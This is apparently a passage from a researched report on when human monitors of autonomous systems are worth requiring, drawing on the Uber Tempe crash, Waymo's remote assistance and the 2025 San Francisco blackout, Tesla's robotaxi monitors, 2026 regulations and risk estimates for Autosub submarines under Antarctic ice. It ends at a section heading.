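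The operator's phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time.

Mackworth's experiment doesn't explain this well, because the streaming began about three minutes before the car reached a public road, not after the operator had tried to watch and gradually tired. The NTSB describes her distraction as typical of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it rarely fails. Researchers have found the same problem in air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and crews of Patriot missile batteries have also relied too heavily on their automation.

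The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. At 11.2 miles a lap, that is only 560,000 miles, too few to justify the confidence that so many laps could inspire. By the rule of three, even driving that far without a death would not rule out a death rate nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

Uber had weakened the other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from its cars and given that person's job of recording events to the first. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements.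 With its braking system active and no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested the same model on a track with a moving dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

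When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited them to four hours per shift in the driver's seat, and installed a camera system that alerted an operator who looked away for several seconds. These measures made it more likely that the operator was watching. Uber also changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's emergency braking, which works even if the operator isn't watching, could stay on.

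### When a monitor is worth the cost

Whether to require a monitor depends on the harm she is likely to prevent and on what she costs. Let *p* be the probability that a mission without her ends in harm that she might have prevented, and let *H* be the size of that harm. Let *q* be the chance that she notices the problem in time, and *s* the chance that her intervention then works. Without a monitor, the expected harm is *pH*. With one, it falls to *pH*(1 − *qs*), but the owners also pay her cost *C* and suffer the expected harm *M* from mistaken interventions. Requiring her pays if

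*pqsH* > *C* + *M*

A monitor can intervene by mistake, for example by making an emergency stop on a busy motorway when nothing is wrong. Even justified interventions can do harm. In an earlier incident in Uber's records, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are illustrative. A survey boat works in a busy bay. Without a monitor, it would hit another vessel on one day in 500, and a collision costs £500,000. A monitor costs £300 a day. One day in 20 she stops the boat needlessly, which wastes £400 of survey time, or £20 a day on average. She notices 80 per cent of impending collisions in time, and 90 per cent of her interventions work. She therefore prevents an expected £720 of harm a day, which is more than the £320 that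 she costs. The result changes with the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Collisions without a monitor | Chance of noticing | Harm she prevents per boat per day | Her cost and mistakes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert monitor per boat | 1 day in 500 | 80% | £720 | £320 | £400 |
| One inattentive monitor per boat | 1 day in 500 | 30% | £270 | £320 | −£50 |
| One monitor for four boats | 1 day in 500 | 60% | £540 | £95 | £445 |
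| One alert monitor per boat, plus an on-board check | 1 day in 5,000 | 80% | £72 | £320 | −£248 |

A live monitor has to notice at least 36 per cent of impending collisions to be worth her cost. Sharing one monitor among four boats is slightly better than giving each boat its own monitor because her wages are spread over four missions, even though she misses more impending collisions. This comparison assumes that the boats rarely need her at the same time.

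In the last arrangement, an on-board check prevents nine out of ten collisions by itself, and the monitor is no longer worth her cost. The calculation probably overstates her value, because it assumes she still notices 80 per cent of the collisions the check misses. Fog or glare that blocks the view of the check's cameras may block hers too.

Improving the system also makes the monitor less useful, because she has fewer failures to catch and is less likely to notice each one when they are rare. If failures become ten times rarer and her chance of noticing each one halves, she prevents a twentieth as much harm.

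Nobody knows the failure probability exactly, which is a good reason to require monitors early on. With the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the boat's monitor pays for herself if the boat would have a collision without her more often than once in 1,125 days. By the rule of three, the owners would need about 3,375 days without a failure to be confident that the rate is lower than that. A fleet of ten boats would accumulate those days in about 11 months. Any collision that a monitor prevented would count as a failure.

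They should also compare the watched boat with one designed to run unwatched. Removing the operator from Uber's car without changing anything else would have been reckless, but she would have been less necessary in a car with working emergency braking and software that accounted for people crossing anywhere.

### How a tired reviewer affects the result

The minefield simulation by Singh and Szajnfarber gives some idea of how much a human reviewer helps. When the AI system judged the route on its own, the vehicle hit one mine in 18.4 per cent of runs and two in 1.6 per cent, or about 0.22 mines per crossing. (Their summary gives 0.26, but the lower figure fits their average crossing time.) Human review added about 26 minutes to the average crossing and eliminated the hits. People who analysed every stretch themselves also avoided all the mines, but took much longer.

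Dividing the 26 minutes by the 0.22 mines gives a delay of about two hours per mine avoided. Leaving aside her wages, the reviewer is therefore worth having if the commander would accept that delay to avoid hitting one mine, as most commanders surely would for a vehicle that leads troops. The averages already include the 40 minutes it takes to clear a mine, so the commander only has to weigh the two hours against the danger of hitting one.

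The early simulation did not include fatigue, but a larger version does. It appears in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a magazine issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). It compares 21 arrangements, each pairing one of seven ways of judging whether a road is clear with one of three ways of choosing another road. The researchers ran each environment 5,000 times. In the fatigue experiment, the maps ranged from 5 by 5 to 15 by 15 junctions, and a quarter of the roads had mines.

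Under the study's assumptions, people become slightly less accurate with each decision and more willing to accept the AI's answer. On grassland, a rested person judges 75 to 85 per cent of roads correctly. After 70 decisions, when accuracy stops falling, the range is roughly 54 to 71 per cent, worse than the AI's 65 to 75.

On small maps, most arrangements led to similar numbers of mine hits. As the maps grew, the results got noticeably worse when people judged every road or approved the AI's judgements. The results stayed steadier when the AI worked alone or when the system sent each road to either a person or the AI, depending on which was better on that terrain. Dividing the work this way lost its advantage when the whole map had only one kind of terrain.

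The simulation shows that the same amount of fatigue can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how much of the work passes through the tired person. It can't show how quickly real people tire, because the researchers chose that rate themselves. They also assumed that a person is always available and never slows down, and that both the person and the AI know exactly how likely they are to be right. Real AI systems are often confidently wrong, which would make an approver's job harder.

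Experiments with real people also give mixed results. In research by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), cited in the simulation paper, AI alone was better at detecting fake reviews than people alone or people working with AI. In a bird-classification task, people and AI together did better than either alone. A monitor's value on one task is therefore weak evidence of her value on another. Her chance of noticing a problem also depends on how long the mission lasts and how many decisions she has to make, so a monitor who is worth having on a short crossing may need a replacement halfway through a long one.

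### When bystanders bear the risk

Many people would object to deciding by cost whether to require a monitor. The woman who died in Tempe did not benefit from whatever Uber saved by removing its second operator, and nobody had asked her whether the risk was acceptable. A company applying the rule to its own accounts will count only the harm it expects to pay for, which may be much less than the harm it causes.

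Counting harm to everyone, whoever pays, solves part of this problem. It doesn't solve all of it, because a large saving shared by many customers could still outweigh a serious risk to a few people who live along the route. A regulator can prevent this by first setting a limit *r* on the risk to bystanders that no saving can offset:

*p*(1 − *qs*) ≤ *r*

Suppose the harbour authority allows the survey boat no more than one collision in 2,000 days. An alert monitor reduces the rate from one in 500 days to about one in 1,800, which is still over the limit, even though she is worth her cost. The on-board check alone reduces it to one in 5,000. The authority should therefore require the check, or something equally effective, and let the owners use cost to choose among the arrangements that meet the limit.

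*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) instead proposes a rule based on the level of risk. AI could make low-risk decisions by itself and moderate-risk decisions under human supervision. In high-risk work, such as controlling surgical robots or autonomous weapons, it would only support a person, who makes the final decision. An advantage of this rule is that bystanders would not have to trust a company's estimate of its own failure rate. But the level of risk doesn't determine whether a person can do the job. Liu and Xu say that human choices must affect the outcome, but in emergency braking, for example, their rule would require a decision that the driver has no time to make.

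Some people would still want a person to make certain decisions, even if she made more mistakes than a machine. They may think, for example, that only a person can take responsibility for a killing. The cost rule can't be used to answer this objection, because it is based only on how often harm occurs and how bad it is. The objection is weaker for a boat that might hit a yacht by accident, because the people on the yacht mainly want to avoid being hit.

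Bystanders have good reason to insist that somebody other than the company checks whether its monitors are watching. Uber had the recordings, and a supervisor could have discovered from a few hours of video that an operator was spending a third of the trip looking down. Such an operator will be looking down when about a third of sudden hazards appear. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to explain how they will manage inattentive operators, and have experts assess the plan before issuing a permit.

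## Driverless cars and help on request

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, and in most services nobody watches the road remotely either. Instead, the company employs people who respond when the car sends a request for help. The rules for driverless cars depend on the difference between this job and live monitoring, though the two can look alike.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. Regulators and manufacturers use it to describe what the person in the car has to do. Her duty changes at each step from Level 2 to Level 4:

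| Level | Who drives | The person's duty | If the system can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person, while the system steers and controls the speed | Watch the road all the time | She must notice and act, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system, within its operating limits | Stay ready to take over | The system asks her to drive, and she must respond |
| 4 | The system, within its operating limits | None | The system brings the car to a safe stop by itself |

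At Level 2, the driver must monitor the car continuously. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) wants taxi services that use Level 2 systems to tell passengers this, and not to call themselves "driverless" or "robotaxi". This would suit Waymo commercially, but it is sensible anyway, since a passenger who thinks the car needs no driver won't object when the driver looks at a phone.

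At Level 3 the driver may look away but not fall asleep, because the car can escalate to her by asking her to take over. Drivers in takeover experiments sometimes needed more than 20 seconds, so the car has to keep driving safely for a while after it asks. Few companies have tried Level 3. One company holds a permit to deploy a Level 3 car in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

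A Level 4 car needs a fallback that requires no human help, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. It might pull onto the shoulder or, if there is nowhere better to go, stop in its lane. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. A Level 5 car would have the same ability without Level 4's operating limits.

A car's automation level describes who is responsible for what, not how well the car drives. A manufacturer could sell a car as Level 2 and later run the same model without a driver as Level 4, but only evidence could show whether the driverless use was safe.

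Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as quoted in Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 One Year On*, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". A car can therefore count as autonomous while someone in an office waits for its requests for help, but not while someone sits in the front seat ready to stop it.

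### A request from a Waymo car

Companies distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a remote assistant at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, can give a lorry information or advice but cannot steer or brake. The lorry's own system acts on that input only if it can find a safe way to do so.

Aurora was answering Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how their remote assistance worked. Waymo's reply came from its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, and describes the process in some detail. A request goes roughly like this:

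1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane or a traffic light without power. It may send a request even if it could proceed confidently.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent who has passed the test for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene. An account on file with the Oregon Legislature describes live pictures from the car's exterior cameras, and the transport newsletter Changing Lanes adds data from its other sensors.
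4. She answers the question, or suggests a lane or a path around the obstacle.
5. The car compares her advice with what its sensors now detect, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. She returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

The car stays in control of the driving throughout. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent proposes a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross that route. Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission both ways, and McNamara claims the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before the agent replies.

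A separate team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. Its members can also prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026 they had done this only in training. After a collision, the car pulls over whether or not a person confirms the collision, so its sensors have to detect anyone underneath, which Cruise's car failed to do in 2023.

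The agent sees a scene only after the car has recognised that it might need help, so she can't catch a mistake when the car detects no problem. She can't prevent most sudden collisions either. Uber's car in Tempe had less than six seconds between detecting the pedestrian and hitting her, so an answer that took "a matter of seconds" might have come too late. McNamara accepts this and leaves it entirely to the car to avoid collisions.

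Remote agents can also give a car wrong information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is fairly convincing for advice about which path to take, because the car can see a wall or a cyclist in the way. It is much less convincing when the car asks about a fact, since it asks because it is unsure and may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

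### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars, although some cars are always parked or charging. About half of the agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The same post reports more than 400,000 rides and 4 million miles a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of an agent's time covers about 34 rides and 340 miles. The average ride can therefore get at most about 1 minute and 46 seconds of an agent's attention, and less if agents are ever idle. That is too little for Waymo to be secretly driving its cars from an office, but the cars could still depend on help a lot or very little.

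None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles request help. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and argues that it would mislead people, because the car resolves most requests itself. This argument has some merit, but regulators preparing for an emergency need to know how many requests arrive in a normal hour and how many of them make a car wait. Motional, another of the seven, instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6 per cent by 2026. Its cars have evidently got better at driving around such obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions rose or fell.

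Much of the senator's report concerns latency, the delay on the link. Waymo's latency is typically 150 milliseconds one way to its American centres and 250 to its foreign ones. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. The senator treats such delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. When an agent is advising a stationary car, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters because she takes several seconds to respond, but the wait for a free agent can matter much more.

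Answering requests probably suits people better than watching a screen for rare failures, since each request gives the agent something to do. Fatigue remains a risk, and companies manage it differently. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Aurora also requires its lorries to stay safe if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the motorway.

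### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, as an extra precaution, a car would request confirmation from a human agent before going.

According to Waymo's filing to the CPUC, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to reply, and some cars waited at dark junctions for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

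One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars had crowded the junction outside his flat and that his own driver had to swerve between them to reach him. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

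Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) blamed a sudden spike in confirmation requests, which had created a backlog. Several facts support this explanation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so they were able to handle them. Over 96 per cent of the long stops ended when the car drove on by itself, as one would expect from cars that were waiting for an answer and not broken. That leaves about 63 stops that ended with somebody retrieving the car, and SFCTA also counts at least 63 retrievals. (SFCTA's figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars can't be right if only 829 were there. It probably counts stops.)

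The explanation still relies on Waymo's own data. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo hasn't separated them from the rest. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for each car. There was very likely a backlog, but outsiders can't tell how far it exceeded the agents' capacity.

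A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose that *N* cars share *c* agents, each answer takes an agent *s* minutes, and each car drives for *z* minutes after one answer before it needs the next. If all the agents are busy, together they give *c*/*s* answers a minute, so each car receives one every *Ns*/*c* minutes. It spends *z* of those minutes driving and the rest waiting:

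*W* = *Ns*/*c* − *z*

With 829 cars, 70 agents and an invented figure of half a minute per answer, *Ns*/*c* is 5.9 minutes. If each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving, the agents keep up, and a car waits only the half minute that the answer takes. The wait rises to just under a minute if each car needs an answer after every 5 minutes of driving, and to nearly 4 minutes if it needs one after every 2. The agents keep up until the driving time between requests falls to about five and a half minutes. Below that, each minute less of driving between requests adds a minute to the wait. The real figures would differ, since the 829 cars were not all in the area at once and the agents also served other cities.

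Waiting cars also made the problem worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a junction could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for agents who handle each car as a separate request. Testing cars separately can miss the problem too, since engineers could have sent one car through a dark junction thousands of times without discovering what would happen when hundreds did it together. The rule of three assumes that missions don't affect one another, and that evening they plainly did.

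The power cut also shows that Waymo's agents did more than give "advice". According to the filing, a car that requests confirmation at a dark traffic light waits until an agent has dealt with the request. In Baum and Laux's terms, each agent was a gate, even though she never touched the controls, and 70 agents had to serve the whole fleet. Waymo had introduced the confirmations when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

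Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. These changes should help in the next power cut but may not help after an earthquake or in a flood, when many cars could need help for other reasons. A more general remedy would be to limit how long a car may wait in a junction. When the time ran out, the car would stop waiting for an answer and either take its turn or clear the junction and park. Waymo's cars already look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but by the company's account, most of the trouble that evening arose when the connection was working and the agents were busy.

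### Comparing crashes with human drivers

The main evidence that companies offer for driverless cars is crash statistics, which don't include harms such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. In his letter to the senator, McNamara claims that over their first 127 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars were involved in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This figure compares crashes per mile for Waymo's cars with an estimated rate for the human drivers.

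This comparison is better than most for two reasons. First, it covers serious injuries, which people usually report. They often settle minor bumps without telling the police, so counting those makes human drivers look safer than they are. Second, it includes every crash that a car was involved in, whoever was at fault. This matters because driverless cars are often hit from behind. In research cited by the California State Assembly, rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the crashes that companies reported to the state between 2018 and 2022. The driver behind usually gets the blame, but a car that brakes hard for no reason helps to cause such a crash.

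The most obvious objection is that Waymo calculated the figure itself. It publishes crash data that others can check, but the human rate depends on choices about which roads, hours and drivers to compare. Waymo can also suspend its service when conditions are too difficult, as it did during the power cut, while human drivers still have to get home. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a Waymo car can beat the average without being safer than a sober driver in a new car.

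Serious crashes are also rare enough for chance to affect the comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers would have had 30 over the same distance and Waymo's cars had three. That is a 90 per cent reduction, but with only three crashes the 95 per cent range runs from about 71 to 98 per cent. Even a 71 per cent reduction would be a large improvement. A record of 127 million miles is too short to show whether driverless cars kill fewer people, because human drivers would cause only about 1.4 deaths over that distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's fleet was covering that distance again about every seven months, so the evidence on deaths should improve quickly.

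The figure covers cars with remote agents on call, so it includes the effects of any mistakes the agents prevented or caused. It is suitable evidence for continuing the same arrangement, but would be weaker evidence for a fleet with half as many agents per car.

Raw crash counts are much less useful. The Assembly's background paper lists 927 crashes reported to the federal regulator in the 12 months before June 2026, and 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths since 2021. Only seven of the 218 involved serious injuries. These numbers combine crashes from several companies, in cars with and without test drivers, and nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how far the cars drove.

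### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee in the front to supervise it. On 22 January 2026 it started offering rides without this safety monitor. The head of its AI team wrote that "a few" cars would run this way at first, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

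Tesla seems at first to have moved its safety monitors into following cars. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* describes video of cars with nobody in the front seats, closely followed by other Teslas carrying monitors. Somebody in a following car is a live monitor only if she can stop the first car in time, and she sees less of the road ahead than somebody sitting in it. The number of unsupervised cars stayed small for months. Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cites a tracking website that had recorded eight at most, at least four of which had not appeared for 30 days. On the service's first anniversary, a post on X announced that the whole Austin fleet was now unsupervised. Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026) repeats this without independent confirmation,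 on a blog run by a seller of Tesla accessories.

The public evidence for the change was thin. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted it with a video of a ride. Tesla had reported 14 crashes to the federal regulator by mid-February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), and a later count reached 17. An Austin police lieutenant confirmed that there had been no major crashes or traffic tickets. That is mildly reassuring, but Electrek's *Tesla reports another 'Robotaxi' crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026) objects that without mileage figures from Tesla, nobody can tell whether the fleet is getting safer.

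At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, 14 crashes correspond to roughly 7.4 million miles. About 50 cars would have had to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for eight months to cover that distance, and Tesla had started with a dozen. Its cars therefore probably crashed more often than human drivers report crashing. The comparison is biased against Tesla, because companies must report minor collisions that human drivers often don't. But even a low crash rate would have been weak evidence for removing the monitors, because monitors were in the cars for nearly all the early miles.

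Tesla also gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. Its policy director, Karen Steakley, told Markey in a letter that operators normally respond to requests, but may as a last resort drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. At that speed, with a delay of 300 milliseconds, the car moves 1.3 metres before the operator sees it move. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two of the Austin crashes happened under remote control. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. In one of the crashes, in July 2025, an operator took over at the safety monitor's request, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence.

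In June 2025, every car in the Austin service still had a human monitor in the front, so under the British test the cars would not have been travelling autonomously. Steakley nevertheless calls the service "fully autonomous" since that month.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules that changed in 2026 allow cars to run without a live monitor. In exchange, they require evidence before launch and duties in service:

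| | UN rules | California | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| When nobody has to watch | When the manufacturer shows that the system can do the whole driving task safely | When the company holds a driverless permit | When the government has authorised the vehicle for use with no "user-in-charge" |
| Evidence before launch | A safety case, an audited safety management system, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | A safety case and a minimum test mileage | An assessment against published safety principles |
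| Duties in service | Monitoring and reporting | Fast replies to emergency services, clearing emergency zones, reporting stranded cars | A licensed operator responsible for the vehicle |
| Status in autumn 2026 | Adopted in June, not yet binding | In force, with some parts phased in | Passenger permits in force, most of the rest expected in late 2027 |

The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first global framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026. It consists of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel technical regulation for countries with a different approval system. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as the core of the framework, much as in UL 4600. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so Regulation 185 could not bind anybody before the end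 of 2026. The parallel regulation takes effect through national law. Canada, for example, is expected to update its standards in the coming years, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The international motoring federation, FIA, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but warns against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

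Britain divides vehicles according to whether somebody inside must be ready to drive. A user-in-charge isn't driving but sits where she could take control, an arrangement that JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* compares to Level 3. A vehicle with no user-in-charge corresponds to Levels 4 and 5 and needs a licensed operator. The rules on permits for driverless passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026. However, the government cannot authorise any vehicle as self-driving until its statement of safety principles takes effect, and it opened a consultation on the draft only in June. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected start of the full Act. Until then, companies can run pilot services under the permits.

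California's rules are the most specific about daily operations. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and, if officials close off an emergency area, direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Remote drivers and assistants need suitable licences and training. The state can now also limit a company's fleet size, hours or area. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act.

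A company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is no more than about 32 times the rate at which human drivers report crashes. Testing over that distance can reveal that a car is obviously unready, but the safety case has to provide the remaining evidence that it is safe.

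The new reporting rules would also exclude most of the long stops during the power cut. A company must report an immobilisation when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Of the 1,593 long stops on 20 December, about 1,530 ended when the car moved off by itself, so they would not count, however long the car had blocked a junction. The CPUC, which regulates robotaxi services separately, uses a broader definition that includes any stop of two minutes or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. California also now limits how long Waymo may take to answer a firefighter's call, but the DMV's announcement mentions no limit on how long a stopped car may block a firefighter's way.

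## Missions beyond contact under ice and in space

A robotaxi at a dark junction can wait for an answer because it has a link to someone who can give one. A submarine under an Antarctic ice shelf has no such link, and a rover on Mars may have to wait up to 40 minutes for an answer. Nobody can monitor either of them live, so people exercise nearly all their control when they approve the plan.

### Why people lose contact under ice

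Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. At 1 megahertz, in the AM broadcasting band, a signal loses almost two-thirds of its amplitude every 25 centimetres. The higher frequencies that satellites use fade even faster. In open water, a survey submarine can surface and raise an aerial, but under an ice shelf, hundreds of metres of ice prevent it from surfacing.

Sound travels much farther than radio waves in water, but only at about 1,500 metres per second. Acoustic modems can send short messages over a few kilometres, though echoes from the ice and the seabed often garble them. If a submarine were 55 kilometres inside the cavity under an ice shelf, its signal would take 37 seconds to reach the ship, if it got there at all, and a reply would take another 37. A submarine that detected ice 100 metres ahead while moving at 1.7 metres per second would hit it in 59 seconds,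 before a reply could arrive, even if the ship answered immediately.

### The loss of Autosub2

In February 2005 the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton lost its submarine Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf. Nobody could recover the wreck, so the board of inquiry could only estimate how likely each explanation was (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It judged a loss of power and an abort command equally likely. It put the chance that the original fault dated from manufacture or assembly at 52 per cent, from maintenance at 25 per cent and from design at 14 per cent. Based on these judgments, the engineers could look first at the electrical connectors and wiring.

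An abort command is a good fallback in open water, where the submarine floats to the surface and a ship collects it. Under an ice shelf, the submarine rises until it meets the ice and stays there. It needs a different fallback, such as turning back to open water, but that requires power, steering and navigation, any of which may have failed.

The board accepted that the engineers had followed sound practices. It mainly criticized their lack of a formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk, which it considered a major management weakness.

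### From fault records to a probability of loss

The centre had such a procedure by the time it sent the next submarine, Autosub3, under the ice. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how it works. The submarine's responsible owner, in this case the centre's director, first sets the highest acceptable probability of loss, based on what the vehicle costs to buy, run and replace. The chief scientist then lists the missions and their distances in each environment. Finally, the engineers estimate the probability of losing the submarine on those missions. If the estimate is above the owner's limit, they have to reduce the risk or drop some missions.

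The loss rate was hard to estimate because the centre had never lost Autosub3 and could not safely run enough missions to measure the rate directly. By the rule of three, the engineers would need about 60 missions under ice without a loss to show that the rate was no more than one in 20.

They did have a record of smaller failures. Autosub3 developed 67 faults in about 2,200 kilometres of trials and surveys between 2005 and 2008, all in open water. The researchers asked experts to estimate the probability that each fault would lead to the loss of the submarine if it occurred in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. Eight experts from other institutions judged 63 of the faults, and three from the centre judged the other four, which had occurred later.

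The outside experts disagreed widely, with their average estimates of the probability of loss per fault under an ice shelf ranging from 7 to 39 per cent. Brito and Griffiths divided them into optimists and pessimists and averaged each group separately, which preserves the disagreement but leaves only two people in the optimistic group for ice shelves. The labels also don't fit every fault. When a line came loose and jammed the propulsion motor, the optimists put the probability of loss at 98 per cent and the pessimists put it at 83 per cent.

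The next step is a survival curve, which gives the probability that the submarine is still safe after a given distance. Medical researchers draw such curves with the Kaplan–Meier method, in which the curve drops each time a patient dies. For a submarine that nobody had ever lost, the curve would stay at 100 per cent. Brito and Griffiths therefore count each fault as a fraction of a loss:

*S*(*r*) = ∏ (1 − *P*<sub>i</sub>/*n*<sub>i</sub>)

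Here *S*(*r*) is the probability of surviving *r* kilometres, *P*<sub>i</sub> is the experts' probability that fault *i* would cause a loss, and *n*<sub>i</sub> is the number of recorded runs that got as far as that fault. The product includes every fault that occurred before *r* kilometres. Suppose that 40 runs reached 20 kilometres and that the rudder jammed there in one of them. If the experts gave this fault a 0.5 probability of causing a loss, the engineers would multiply the survival probability by 1 − 0.5/40, or 0.9875. *Risk analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* adds confidence limits to the method, which are useful because a few serious faults can account for much of the drop in survival probability.

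The first estimates of the probability of loss were far above what the director would accept. For three missions in open water and three of 60 kilometres under the ice shelf, the director's limit was 10 per cent, but the estimate was 26 per cent from the optimists' judgments and 56 per cent from the pessimists'. For a fuller programme that added three missions of 120 kilometres, the limit was 20 per cent and the estimates were 53 and 86 per cent.

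To reduce the risk, the engineers redesigned an actuator (a motor that moves a control surface) that had failed on an earlier mission, and removed that mission's faults from the calculation. They also decided to monitor the submarine for some distance before sending it under the ice, where people can't watch it. On the optimists' curve, the probability of survival falls by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres but by only 2 in the next 70, because faults tend to appear early. A submarine that survives the first 30 kilometres therefore has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving the next 70.

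Monitoring is the more convincing of the two measures. Leaving old faults out of the calculation is reasonable only if the repairs work and cause no new faults, and a team that wants its mission approved may be too quick to believe that they do. The calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would first complete ten short missions without a fault.

### Two more missions under Pine Island Glacier

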